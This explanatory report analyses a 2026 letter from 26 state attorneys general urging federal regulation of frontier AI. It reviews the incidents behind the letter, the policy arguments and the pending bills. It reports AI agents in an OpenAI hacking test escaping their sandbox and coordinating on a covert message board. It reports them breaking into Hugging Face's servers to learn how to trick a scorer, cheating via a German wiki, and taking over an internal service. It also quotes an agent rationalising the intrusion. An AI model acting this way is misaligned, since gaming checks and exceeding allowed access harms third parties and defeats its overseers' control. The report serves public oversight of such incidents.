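# The principles for federal AI legislation in the September 2026 letter from 26 attorneys general

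## The letter, its signatories and its demands

In a letter dated September 23, 2026, and released the next day, the attorneys general of 24 US states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They addressed it to two Republicans, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and two Democrats, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries and Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. New York Attorney General Letitia James led the group, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

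The request followed a series of incidents that summer. In July, AI systems that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and tools. Other developers later acknowledged incidents of their own. The attorneys general concluded that the industry cannot police itself. They accepted that developers may be able to prevent such harm, but doubted that companies with these incentives would act quickly or effectively enough. They therefore asked Congress to pass binding rules and named conditions that any federal law must meet. These conditions complicate the request, because Congress already had proposals to consider that September, and at least one prominent draft would violate one of the conditions.

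### Agents, frontier models and preemption

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. A chatbot might recommend a flight for the user to book, whereas an agent can buy the ticket itself on the airline's website. This difference matters for regulation because an agent's bad decision may take effect before anyone reviews it, while a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once a person acts on it.

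The most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier models, and a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, is a frontier developer. Legislators need a more precise definition, so bills generally define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. A small firm that builds a travel app on top of OpenAI's model is not a frontier developer. The letter is therefore narrower than much of what attorneys general usually pursue in AI, such as deepfakes, scam calls and the software that landlords use to set rents.

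Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Congress can instead set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require employers to pay more. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June 2026, would preempt state laws on the development of certain AI models for three years. StateScoop, a news outlet that covers state government, reported that a coalition of state lawmakers had written to Congress to oppose it.

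### Who signed, and what a signature can do

The official list of signatories includes 24 states, though press reports differ on the number. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives the number as 23 in its headline and text, but its own list names 23 states "in addition to New York", which makes 24. Eight of the states are in the West (California, Oregon, Washington, Nevada, Arizona, New Mexico, Colorado and Hawaii) and four in the Midwest (Wisconsin, Minnesota, Michigan and Illinois). Seven are in the Northeast (New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Massachusetts, Vermont and Maine), and five are further south (Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina and Oklahoma). The District of Columbia and American Samoa, a US territory in the Pacific, bring the total to 26 signatories.

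A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and in most states voters elect one. The office represents the state in court and enforces many laws that protect the public, especially consumer-protection law. Its role in AI has grown because Congress has passed so little legislation on the subject. In a 2025 letter to Congress, 40 attorneys general argued that federal inaction had made state legislatures the default forum for addressing AI risks, and that attorneys general were in most cases left to enforce the resulting laws, StateScoop reported.

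These officials have real power within their own states. On August 24, 2026, Steve Marshall of Alabama announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, requiring OpenAI to hand over documents about the Hugging Face breach. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) wants to establish whether the company violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws.

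The September letter has no legal force. Unlike Johnson and Thune, a state attorney general has no vote in Congress and cannot introduce a bill there, nor can one oblige anyone in Washington to reply. The signatories can still try to persuade, and they have some grounds for thinking it works. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws after attorneys general of both parties rallied against the idea, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025).

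That precedent makes the September letter's prospects look somewhat better than they are. A vote of 99 to 1 has many causes, and in 2025 the attorneys general were asking senators to reject a proposal. Now they want a new statute, which must pass both chambers and then be signed by the president or survive a veto. Connecticut Daily Intel reported in September that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for federal AI regulation.

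The letter may have more effect as a notice to congressional staff and AI developers. Staff can learn from it what the officials who would enforce a federal statute in the states expect it to contain. The signatories also put developers on notice by writing that they were already working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws. A week earlier, James had urged AI workers to report unsafe conduct through her office's whistleblower portal.

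### What the attorneys general want in a federal law

Several of the signatories' offices published announcements that summarise the letter. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the staff of Kwame Raoul reduced its demands to five principles. Any regulatory scheme that Congress considers must include:

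1. Federal oversight of safety testing and standards. Experts in AI model safety would lead it, and consistent performance benchmarks (fixed tests that allow one model to be compared with another) would back it up.
2. A uniform and transparent response to AI incidents, led by government, with public findings from which the whole industry can learn.
3. Safety infrastructure, and experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization".
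4. International cooperation to pace the advance of AI and to prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work.
5. No preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal protections.

Connecticut Daily Intel, working from the letter itself, reported one more demand, for safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. Such behavior suppresses competition, for instance when companies agree to limit production or when a dominant company uses its position to shut out rivals. The five-point Illinois list omits this demand, though nothing suggests that the coalition cares less about it.

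The list gives little detail on how a law would work. It names no federal agency, sets no computing threshold above which a developer would be covered, and proposes no penalty. The third principle leaves unclear whether the experienced leaders would work inside or outside the companies. An obvious reason to leave out such details is that 26 offices can agree on principles far more easily than on statutory wording. But as a result, supporters of two very different bills could both claim that theirs satisfies the first four principles.

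The fifth principle leaves much less room for interpretation, because a bill either displaces state law or doesn't, and either lets state officials enforce the federal rules or doesn't. The attorneys general wrote that a law *must* include all of the principles, so a bill that created an excellent federal testing regime but preempted state law would fail by their standard. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) highlights only this principle directly beneath its headline. Oregon's Dan Rayfield made the same point when he said Congress should set real safety standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act" (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*).

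Ellison argues for regulating AI on the ground that government already regulates everything from aircraft to aspirin to protect public health. The comparison supports the first principle well, since both industries work under expert federal agencies and neither has withered. It supports the fifth less well, because federal law leaves the states very little room to regulate aviation safety, and few people would want each state to certify its own airliners. Anyone who uses the analogy has to explain why AI models, which also cross state lines, should be treated differently. One possible answer is that aviation already has a federal regulator and AI does not, so states that gave up their laws now would have only the promise of one in return.

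The attorneys general also quote AI developers to support their position. *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), a release from the office of Michigan's Dana Nessel published by The Alpena News, cites a call by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". This helps the coalition because it is difficult to dismiss federal rules as hostile to the industry when a leading company asks for them. But a call for national regulation is at least as consistent with a single federal standard that replaces state laws as with a federal minimum that states can exceed, so the quotation supports the letter's first principle without strengthening the fifth.

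### How bipartisan is the coalition?

The official announcements accurately describe the coalition as bipartisan, but Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma is the only Republican signatory. Some of the rhetoric around the release did little to attract other Republicans, such as when William Tong of Connecticut called President Trump "worse than useless".

Republican attorneys general were also concerned. Seven weeks earlier, on August 3, fifteen of them had written to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about the same breach at Hugging Face. Brenna Bird of Iowa led the group. The other fourteen came from six southern states (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Alabama, Florida and South Carolina), four in the Midwest (Nebraska, Kansas, Missouri and Indiana), three in the West (Utah, Idaho and Montana) and Pennsylvania. Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, identified the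 group as Republican. Only Drummond signed both letters, which together carry the signatures of attorneys general from 38 of the 50 states.

The August letter is at least as harsh as the September one. In the text released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the signatories wrote that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe "poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", and that the company may have violated state and federal law. Bird was blunter in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), saying that the AI had "weaponized itself".

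The signatories made three demands of OpenAI. First, they told the company to preserve its records in eleven categories, from the intrusion itself to any internal complaints about safeguards, and reminded Altman that a court can punish a company for losing evidence. Second, OpenAI had to make sure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. Third, it had to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. According to Connecticut Daily Intel, OpenAI answered that outside advisers were helping it examine the breach, that its board's safety committee was overseeing the work, and that the results would be made public.

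The third of these demands goes further in one respect than anything in the September list. Bird's group wanted OpenAI to halt tests that measure how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, and a developer that stops running them also stops learning how dangerous those abilities are. The September signatories would continue safety testing under the oversight of federal experts. Both positions respond to the same incident. Ordering the company to stop until it takes more care makes sense if the main problem was its carelessness, while oversight is the natural remedy if the problem was that nobody outside the company had any say over the test.

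The fifteen did not ask Congress for a law in their August letter. They wrote as enforcers of existing statutes and promised that state attorneys general would step in when OpenAI's actions put their citizens at risk. A Republican attorney general could have several reasons for not seeking a federal law. One might believe that consumer-protection and data-privacy law already covers this conduct, so that a new federal regulator would add cost and little else. Another might worry about competition with other countries, which would make the fourth principle, on pacing AI by international agreement, especially unwelcome. Marshall expressed a similar concern when he announced Alabama's subpoena, saying that states have to protect their consumers while striking a balance that fosters innovation and keeps America globally competitive. His colleagues may think otherwise, and a letter to a company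 about its records was an unlikely place to set out their views on federal legislation.

The parties are closer on preemption than the September signatures suggest. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists the signatories of a November 2025 letter urging Congress not to ban state AI laws, and they include six states that later joined Bird's letter (Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Utah). Oklahoma did not sign the November letter, but a missing signature does not prove support for preemption. *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, a blog post from the law firm Cohen Seglias, notes that Tim Griffin of Arkansas, who also did not sign, had praised the removal of an earlier ban on state regulation. The principle that the September coalition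 guards most closely therefore also has the widest proven Republican support, while for new federal oversight of AI developers the coalition can point to Drummond.

At least one signatory has also shown some flexibility. Phil Weiser of Colorado, who signed the September letter, had earlier told Congress that it would be appropriate for a robust and protective federal AI framework to preempt state regulation, provided that state attorneys general could enforce it (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*). That position keeps only the half of the fifth principle that concerns state enforcement. A bill based on it would test the coalition's unity more than a bill that offered the states nothing.

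## From escaped AI agents to national security

The attorneys general want a federal law because of what AI agents did at a handful of companies in the spring and summer of 2026. Their description of these incidents is mostly accurate, though it gives the wrong month for one important figure. Their inference from the incidents to a threat to national security is weaker, and the official summaries of the letter contain too little argument to support it.

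### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures the model's hacking ability to decide which safeguards the model needs. In July 2026 it was using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers with no open connection to the internet. Most of the later trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

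Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks set up an improvised message board, shared their findings and got onto the internet. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face access credentials exposed online and shared them with the rest. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used credentials and previously unknown security flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

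Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and the company disclosed this on July 21. The attorneys general are therefore right that OpenAI admitted its part within a week.

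They also accuse the company of downplaying the incident. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had gone "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". According to Connecticut Daily Intel, the attorneys general took this to mean that a few agents were involved. The statement mentioned a combination of models but did not give a number of agents, and a single model can run as thousands of agents at once. Still, few readers would have pictured hundreds of attackers, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the later count with an earlier belief that there were one or two. OpenAI had connected the two events only the day before and labelled its findings preliminary, so the vagueness may have been honest.

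The count came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which investigated at OpenAI's request. According to their summary, posted by Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood, about 1,200 agents were on the message board between July 7 and July 13, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had needed only about four hours to develop a cheat that worked on any task. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the cheated answers. This corrected OpenAI's first report, which said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

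According to Connecticut Daily Intel, the attorneys general wrote in their September letter that a swarm of more than 1,200 agents had collaborated as early as May. This wrongly combines two separate findings. Agents did begin leaving messages for one another in May, but the figure of 1,200 is from one week in July, after OpenAI had repaired the affected system and thereby erased the earlier message board. OpenAI also says it has no evidence that its agents' use of exposed Hugging Face credentials in May was connected to the July intrusion. There is still some connection between the two months, because the research model behind the July attack had trained while the first board was in use.

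Mack notes that the fifteen Republican attorneys general used another number, 17,000 "attacker actions", in their August letter to OpenAI and took it from Hugging Face's interim report. The September letter does not include it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, and cautions that they "do not make a rogue AI". That caution is fair, because automated attacks generate long logs even when they achieve little. The 41 servers and four repositories are a better guide to the harm.

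The letter's most serious charge is that OpenAI knew what its agents were capable of and failed to monitor them adequately. OpenAI's own account largely bears this out:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
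- On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nguyen, summarising the letter for Oregon, wrote that OpenAI "didn't monitor them or stop them". This is slightly overstated, because some monitoring was in place and it worked. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several of the warnings it had.

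### The German wiki and the other companies

In early September, Reuters reported that AI agents had also taken over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had spent part of August searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents and found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents had used it to trade answers to a timed test. Within days, Reuters reported at least ten more affected sites.

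The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI disclosed the takeover only after the news broke. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure*, gives the same order of events and adds, citing Reuters, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also says OpenAI stayed silent for weeks. OpenAI replied that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. It also said it had acted in good faith by disclosing relevant incidents and working with outside experts.

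The reply explains why one report omitted the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere. On July 28 the company said publicly that it had found no other activity on the same level of severity or scale as the Hugging Face breach. It may not have known about the wiki then. But thousands of agents on an outside website are surely comparable in scale, even if much less severe, and OpenAI didn't correct its statement until reporters had the story.

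The other disclosures are much less detailed. Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their agents had entered the open web and performed "dangerous and unlawful actions", in the words of the Illinois Attorney General, whose summary gives no date, victim or damage for either company. "Unlawful" is a legal conclusion, and the companies may not have used the word. Connecticut Daily Intel adds that at least one Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, reported something similar. These cases make it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as one company's carelessness, but they are little evidence of how serious the problem is elsewhere.

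### Were these crimes?

Laid out step by step, the coalition's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person had done what the agents did, it would probably have been a crime.
2. Reinforcement learning produces this behaviour, so it will happen again.
3. More capable agents could do the same to banks, critical infrastructure and national defence.
4. Companies' incentives make it unlikely that they will prevent this adequately by themselves.
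5. Congress must therefore regulate now.

The first premise is hard to deny in the Hugging Face case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) refers to an undisclosed number of acts that would be felonies if a human had committed them. The agents' written reasoning also contains something that resembles intent. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) quotes an agent that noted that the break-in was outside the scope of its assignment, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

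The wiki is a weaker case. DseWiki invites its users to edit it, and 15,000 unwelcome edits look more like spam than burglary.

But even where the premise is true, it does not show that a new federal regulator is needed. Nobody can prosecute an agent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so criminal laws that depend on a person's intent may not apply to anyone. Civil law, however, depends much less on intent. Alabama has already used its consumer-protection powers to demand OpenAI's documents, and a company in Hugging Face's position could at least consider suing for its losses. Someone can therefore fully accept the comparison with crime and still think existing law is adequate. The comparison is mainly an argument against treating the incident as a technical glitch.

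### Will reinforcement learning make it happen again?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. Training then makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. If the grader checks only whether the answer is right, it rewards a stolen answer as much as an honest one. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. In a well-known early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

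OpenAI found more worrying examples when it looked back at the training behind the July incident. One agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward, so training reinforced this behavior. As one of the training runs went on, agents more often probed the computers around a task in this way and improvised ways to communicate with each other.

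OpenAI thus concedes much of the attorneys general's explanation, though more cautiously. The Illinois Attorney General calls the behaviour "a direct result" of training and adds that the industry had known about it for years, while OpenAI writes that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed". OpenAI's technical report describes what happened in July as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long working times and messages from other agents. The company later tested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, and found that this setup could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than a hundred.

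That result is encouraging for ChatGPT's users but less reassuring about the next internal test, because developers deliberately switch protections off in such tests to measure the most dangerous things a model can do. The conditions behind the "outlier" also seem unlikely to stay rare. Companies want agents that can work longer and in teams, and OpenAI admits that at the scale of its training it struggles to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

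Another incident like the Hugging Face one is not inevitable. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the grader rewards, and developers can change the grader. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such training would have to work very reliably, though, because when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on its test in July, hundreds of them copied what a few had discovered.

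The behaviour had recurred before the attorneys general wrote their letter. OpenAI's agents built a message board in May, built another in July after the first had disappeared, and also used several outside websites. The Decoder reported in July that METR had recorded more cheating attempts from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other publicly tested model. This evidence supports a more modest premise, that such behaviour will recur unless developers work hard to prevent it. That premise is enough for the coalition's argument if the coalition is right about the incentives.

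### Banks, power grids and the armed forces

The attorneys general warn that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". This is a forecast, since none of the incidents in the official summaries involved a bank, a power company or the armed forces.

Some of it is well supported. Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff noticed and stopped the agents, but the agents still got deep into its systems. OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can now successfully attack "hardened production environments", meaning live systems with strengthened security. Many hospitals and small banks have weaker defences. In late August, Basu reports, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning that the world has only a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread and sophisticated AI-powered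 attacks.

The forecast lacks a reason for agents to attack such targets. The agents chose Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold material about their test, and a bank holds nothing that helps an agent cheat on ExploitGym. Even a more capable agent would need a task that leads it to the bank.

Such tasks are easy to imagine. On May 8, two months before the intrusion, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not open. It tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access and failed. The task was ordinary office work and had nothing to do with hacking. An agent that keeps a company's accounts would be in much the same position if it needed a record from the company's bank.

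Agents can also do damage without attacking anything. The sheer volume of their activity caused the July 4 outage at OpenAI. OpenAI could take the affected service offline and rebuild it over the next few days, but a hospital might not have that option.

A few of the agents refused to take part in the intrusion, and one of them called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning log. Basu notes that another agent chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but continued to use the access that others had obtained. This restraint probably limited the harm in July, but it is too inconsistent for a bank to rely on.

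The case is weakest for military defence. The armed forces keep their classified networks separate from the public internet, and nothing in these incidents shows an agent crossing such a gap. The warning is plausible if "national security" also includes the financial system and the electricity supply, as many officials would say. The evidence for it is one serious intrusion, several lesser ones and the models' growing abilities.

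### Escaped agents and human attackers

All the incidents the attorneys general cite involved agents acting against their developers' wishes. AI can also threaten a bank in a more familiar way, when an agent obeys a user who tells it to rob the bank.

OpenAI expects this second danger to grow. In its August report, it predicted that attackers would copy the methods of its runaway agents and deliberately use coordinated groups of agents, which it called "a credible near-term threat".

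That prediction makes the attorneys general's fears for banks and infrastructure more plausible. But it concerns crime outside AI companies rather than failures inside them, so it does not show that agents will escape from their developers and attack such targets unprompted.

The two dangers need different remedies. Isolation, monitoring and better training can stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, but they do nothing about a criminal who gives it criminal instructions, and a more obedient agent may even suit the criminal better. A law on how OpenAI conducts its internal tests would not affect an extortionist who uses an open model, which anyone can download. Requiring developers to check who their customers are might hinder an extortionist who pays for a commercial model. OpenAI's report adds that basic security measures, such as giving each user only the access they need, matter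 as much as ever, so a water company can reduce both dangers by securing its own systems.

Even so, both dangers arise because models have become very good at hacking. Expert testing before release, the first of the letter's principles, would give a government information about both. The prospect of criminals using such models therefore strengthens the case for measuring what models can do, but it adds little to the case for supervising how developers contain their agents, which is based on the summer's incidents.

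### Incentives and urgency

The coalition's fourth premise is that the companies' "incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed or effectiveness". OpenAI's behaviour provides evidence both for and against this.

The company made considerable sacrifices after the breach, which suggests it cared about more than its next product. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, although it limited their inquiry to one week.

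Before the breach, however, OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on its hacking tests, though it already used the software elsewhere and could easily have done so. It also resumed those tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of part of its system.

OpenAI also handled the two episodes differently. It admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face episode the day after it made the connection, when a victim had already gone public. It kept quiet for weeks about the wiki episode, in which no victim had spoken up. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but these fit the suspicion that the company responds faster to publicity than to conscience.

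The standard economic explanation for why voluntary effort falls short in cases like this is that a developer gains from testing quickly, while strangers bear part of the harm from an accident. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up after OpenAI's agents. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts that wiki and five other affected ones, told Reuters that the company had not been in touch. He also thought it important not to blame the AI, because he believed it had only done what its makers created it to do.

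A sceptic could reasonably attribute the events of July to confusion more than greed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. Better internal communication might have prevented the breach, and no profit motive discouraged it. This weakens the coalition's explanation more than its conclusion, because the public needs protection from a company's confusion as much as from its greed.

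One argument for Congress to act now is that it may have little time. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match those that attacked Hugging Face. But this also limits what Congress can achieve, since an American statute would have little hold over foreign developers or models that people have already downloaded. Legislators acting in haste may also write rules around one memorable accident, which tend to prevent only that accident. OpenAI itself cautions that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

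One lesson of the July incident for the bill's drafters is that a law would have made a difference only if it covered how companies isolate and monitor their models during training and testing. The model that led the attack was never meant for release, so a law that applied only when a developer put a model on the market would not have covered it. A duty to report incidents would not have helped during the week in which OpenAI did not know that it was the attacker.

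### The rival argument from China

Opponents of regulation also argue from national security. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. If AI is a race, the greatest danger is that China builds the most capable systems first and uses them for espionage, cyberattacks and weapons. On this view, rules that slow American developers make the country less safe, even if each rule looks sensible by itself. Steve Marshall's remark about keeping America globally competitive reflects a mild version of this concern.

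The two arguments conflict less than their advocates often suggest. By July 19 OpenAI's agents had obtained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If a company's software can get that access by accident, a foreign intelligence service that seeks it presumably can too. A lead over China is worth little if Chinese spies can copy the models that provide it, so someone who wants America to win the race has good reason to want tighter security inside American labs and to accept some delay to get it.

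The incident at a Chinese lab complicates both sides' arguments. It suggests that developers there have the same trouble controlling their agents. If so, getting ahead would not protect either country from its own accidents. But the next swarm to reach an American bank could also come from a foreign lab that Congress cannot regulate, and Americans would then want the best defensive AI available. The race argument is most persuasive here, because a more capable model directly improves security. Hugging Face's staff used open models to help reconstruct the July attack, and OpenAI argues that capable models let defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

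Safety conflicts with keeping the American lead over China when it requires developers to stop. OpenAI's pause delayed its frontier research, and a law that imposed similar pauses on every American developer would give Chinese companies time to catch up. How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead and on what China does in the meantime. In their fourth principle, which also reflects their fear of superintelligence, the attorneys general try to avoid this choice by having countries slow down together. That depends on China's agreement, which neither they nor Congress can ensure.

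## The federal AI bills pending in September 2026

Congress had several AI proposals pending when the attorneys general wrote. The most detailed one aimed at frontier developers was the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described it as the most overarching of the bipartisan safety measures. The others covered less ground or existed only as drafts. The FRONTIER Act sets numerical thresholds for which companies and models it covers, a question the letter leaves open. A serious flaw is that some of the year's most capable models probably fall outside those thresholds.

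### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft. Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment, and Congress cannot pass one until a member introduces it. Four colleagues, two from each party, backed the act from the start. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), lists the draft's four titles as frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The 269-page draft also included text from a dozen other bipartisan bills, among them one on liquid cooling for AI.

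The draft's frontier title, the part relevant to the letter, placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft soon drew opposition over its effect on state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

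On July 23 the same six members introduced the frontier part as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. According to a congressional release carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors had revised the text over seven weeks of feedback and narrowed its preemption of state law. Roll Call's September article still attributes the draft's three-year preemption to the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject.

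The sponsors want national rules on catastrophic risk to replace differing state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called his own bill imperfect and only a first step, but wanted something that could pass.

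Two days before the introduction, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as exactly the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. But the incident could have had little influence on the bill's wording, because the printed text is time-stamped the morning of July 22. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that a month later Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models because of the intrusion.

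### The other proposals

The closest Senate counterpart is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems to judge how likely they are to cause harmful incidents, such as escaping human control. The bill was still pending in September. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

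Senate Majority Leader John Thune, one of the letter's addressees, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not released it by September 15, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whom it would bind. Aides said it built on similar legislation about AI innovation and accountability, which the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. Thune thought it was the right approach but was unsure whether it would gain any support.

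Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had meanwhile revived the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952). The bill would write CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, into law. It would also create testbeds with the national laboratories, offer research prizes and form an international coalition on AI standards, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). These provisions put no obvious burden on frontier developers. An earlier version still failed in 2024, when its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill and a few Senate Republicans resisted. One of them, Ted Cruz of Texas, now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

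Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a much broader draft of nearly 300 pages, called the Trump America AI Act. It covers the internet as well as AI, including the legal protections for websites that host users' posts. She had not introduced it when Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) appeared in March.

Another House bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, goes further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. It would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A built-in switch would be useful if agents escaped, but only if somebody noticed in time, and in July OpenAI did not.

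### How far the bills had got

On September 17 the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was almost certainly not one of the 11. The House Science Committee had taken up ten AI bills by mid-July, before the FRONTIER Act existed. The committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee approved measures such as the AI Security and Innovation Act. On August 24 Subramanyam was still asking for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. In early September the bill-tracking site LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed only that the bill had been introduced and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

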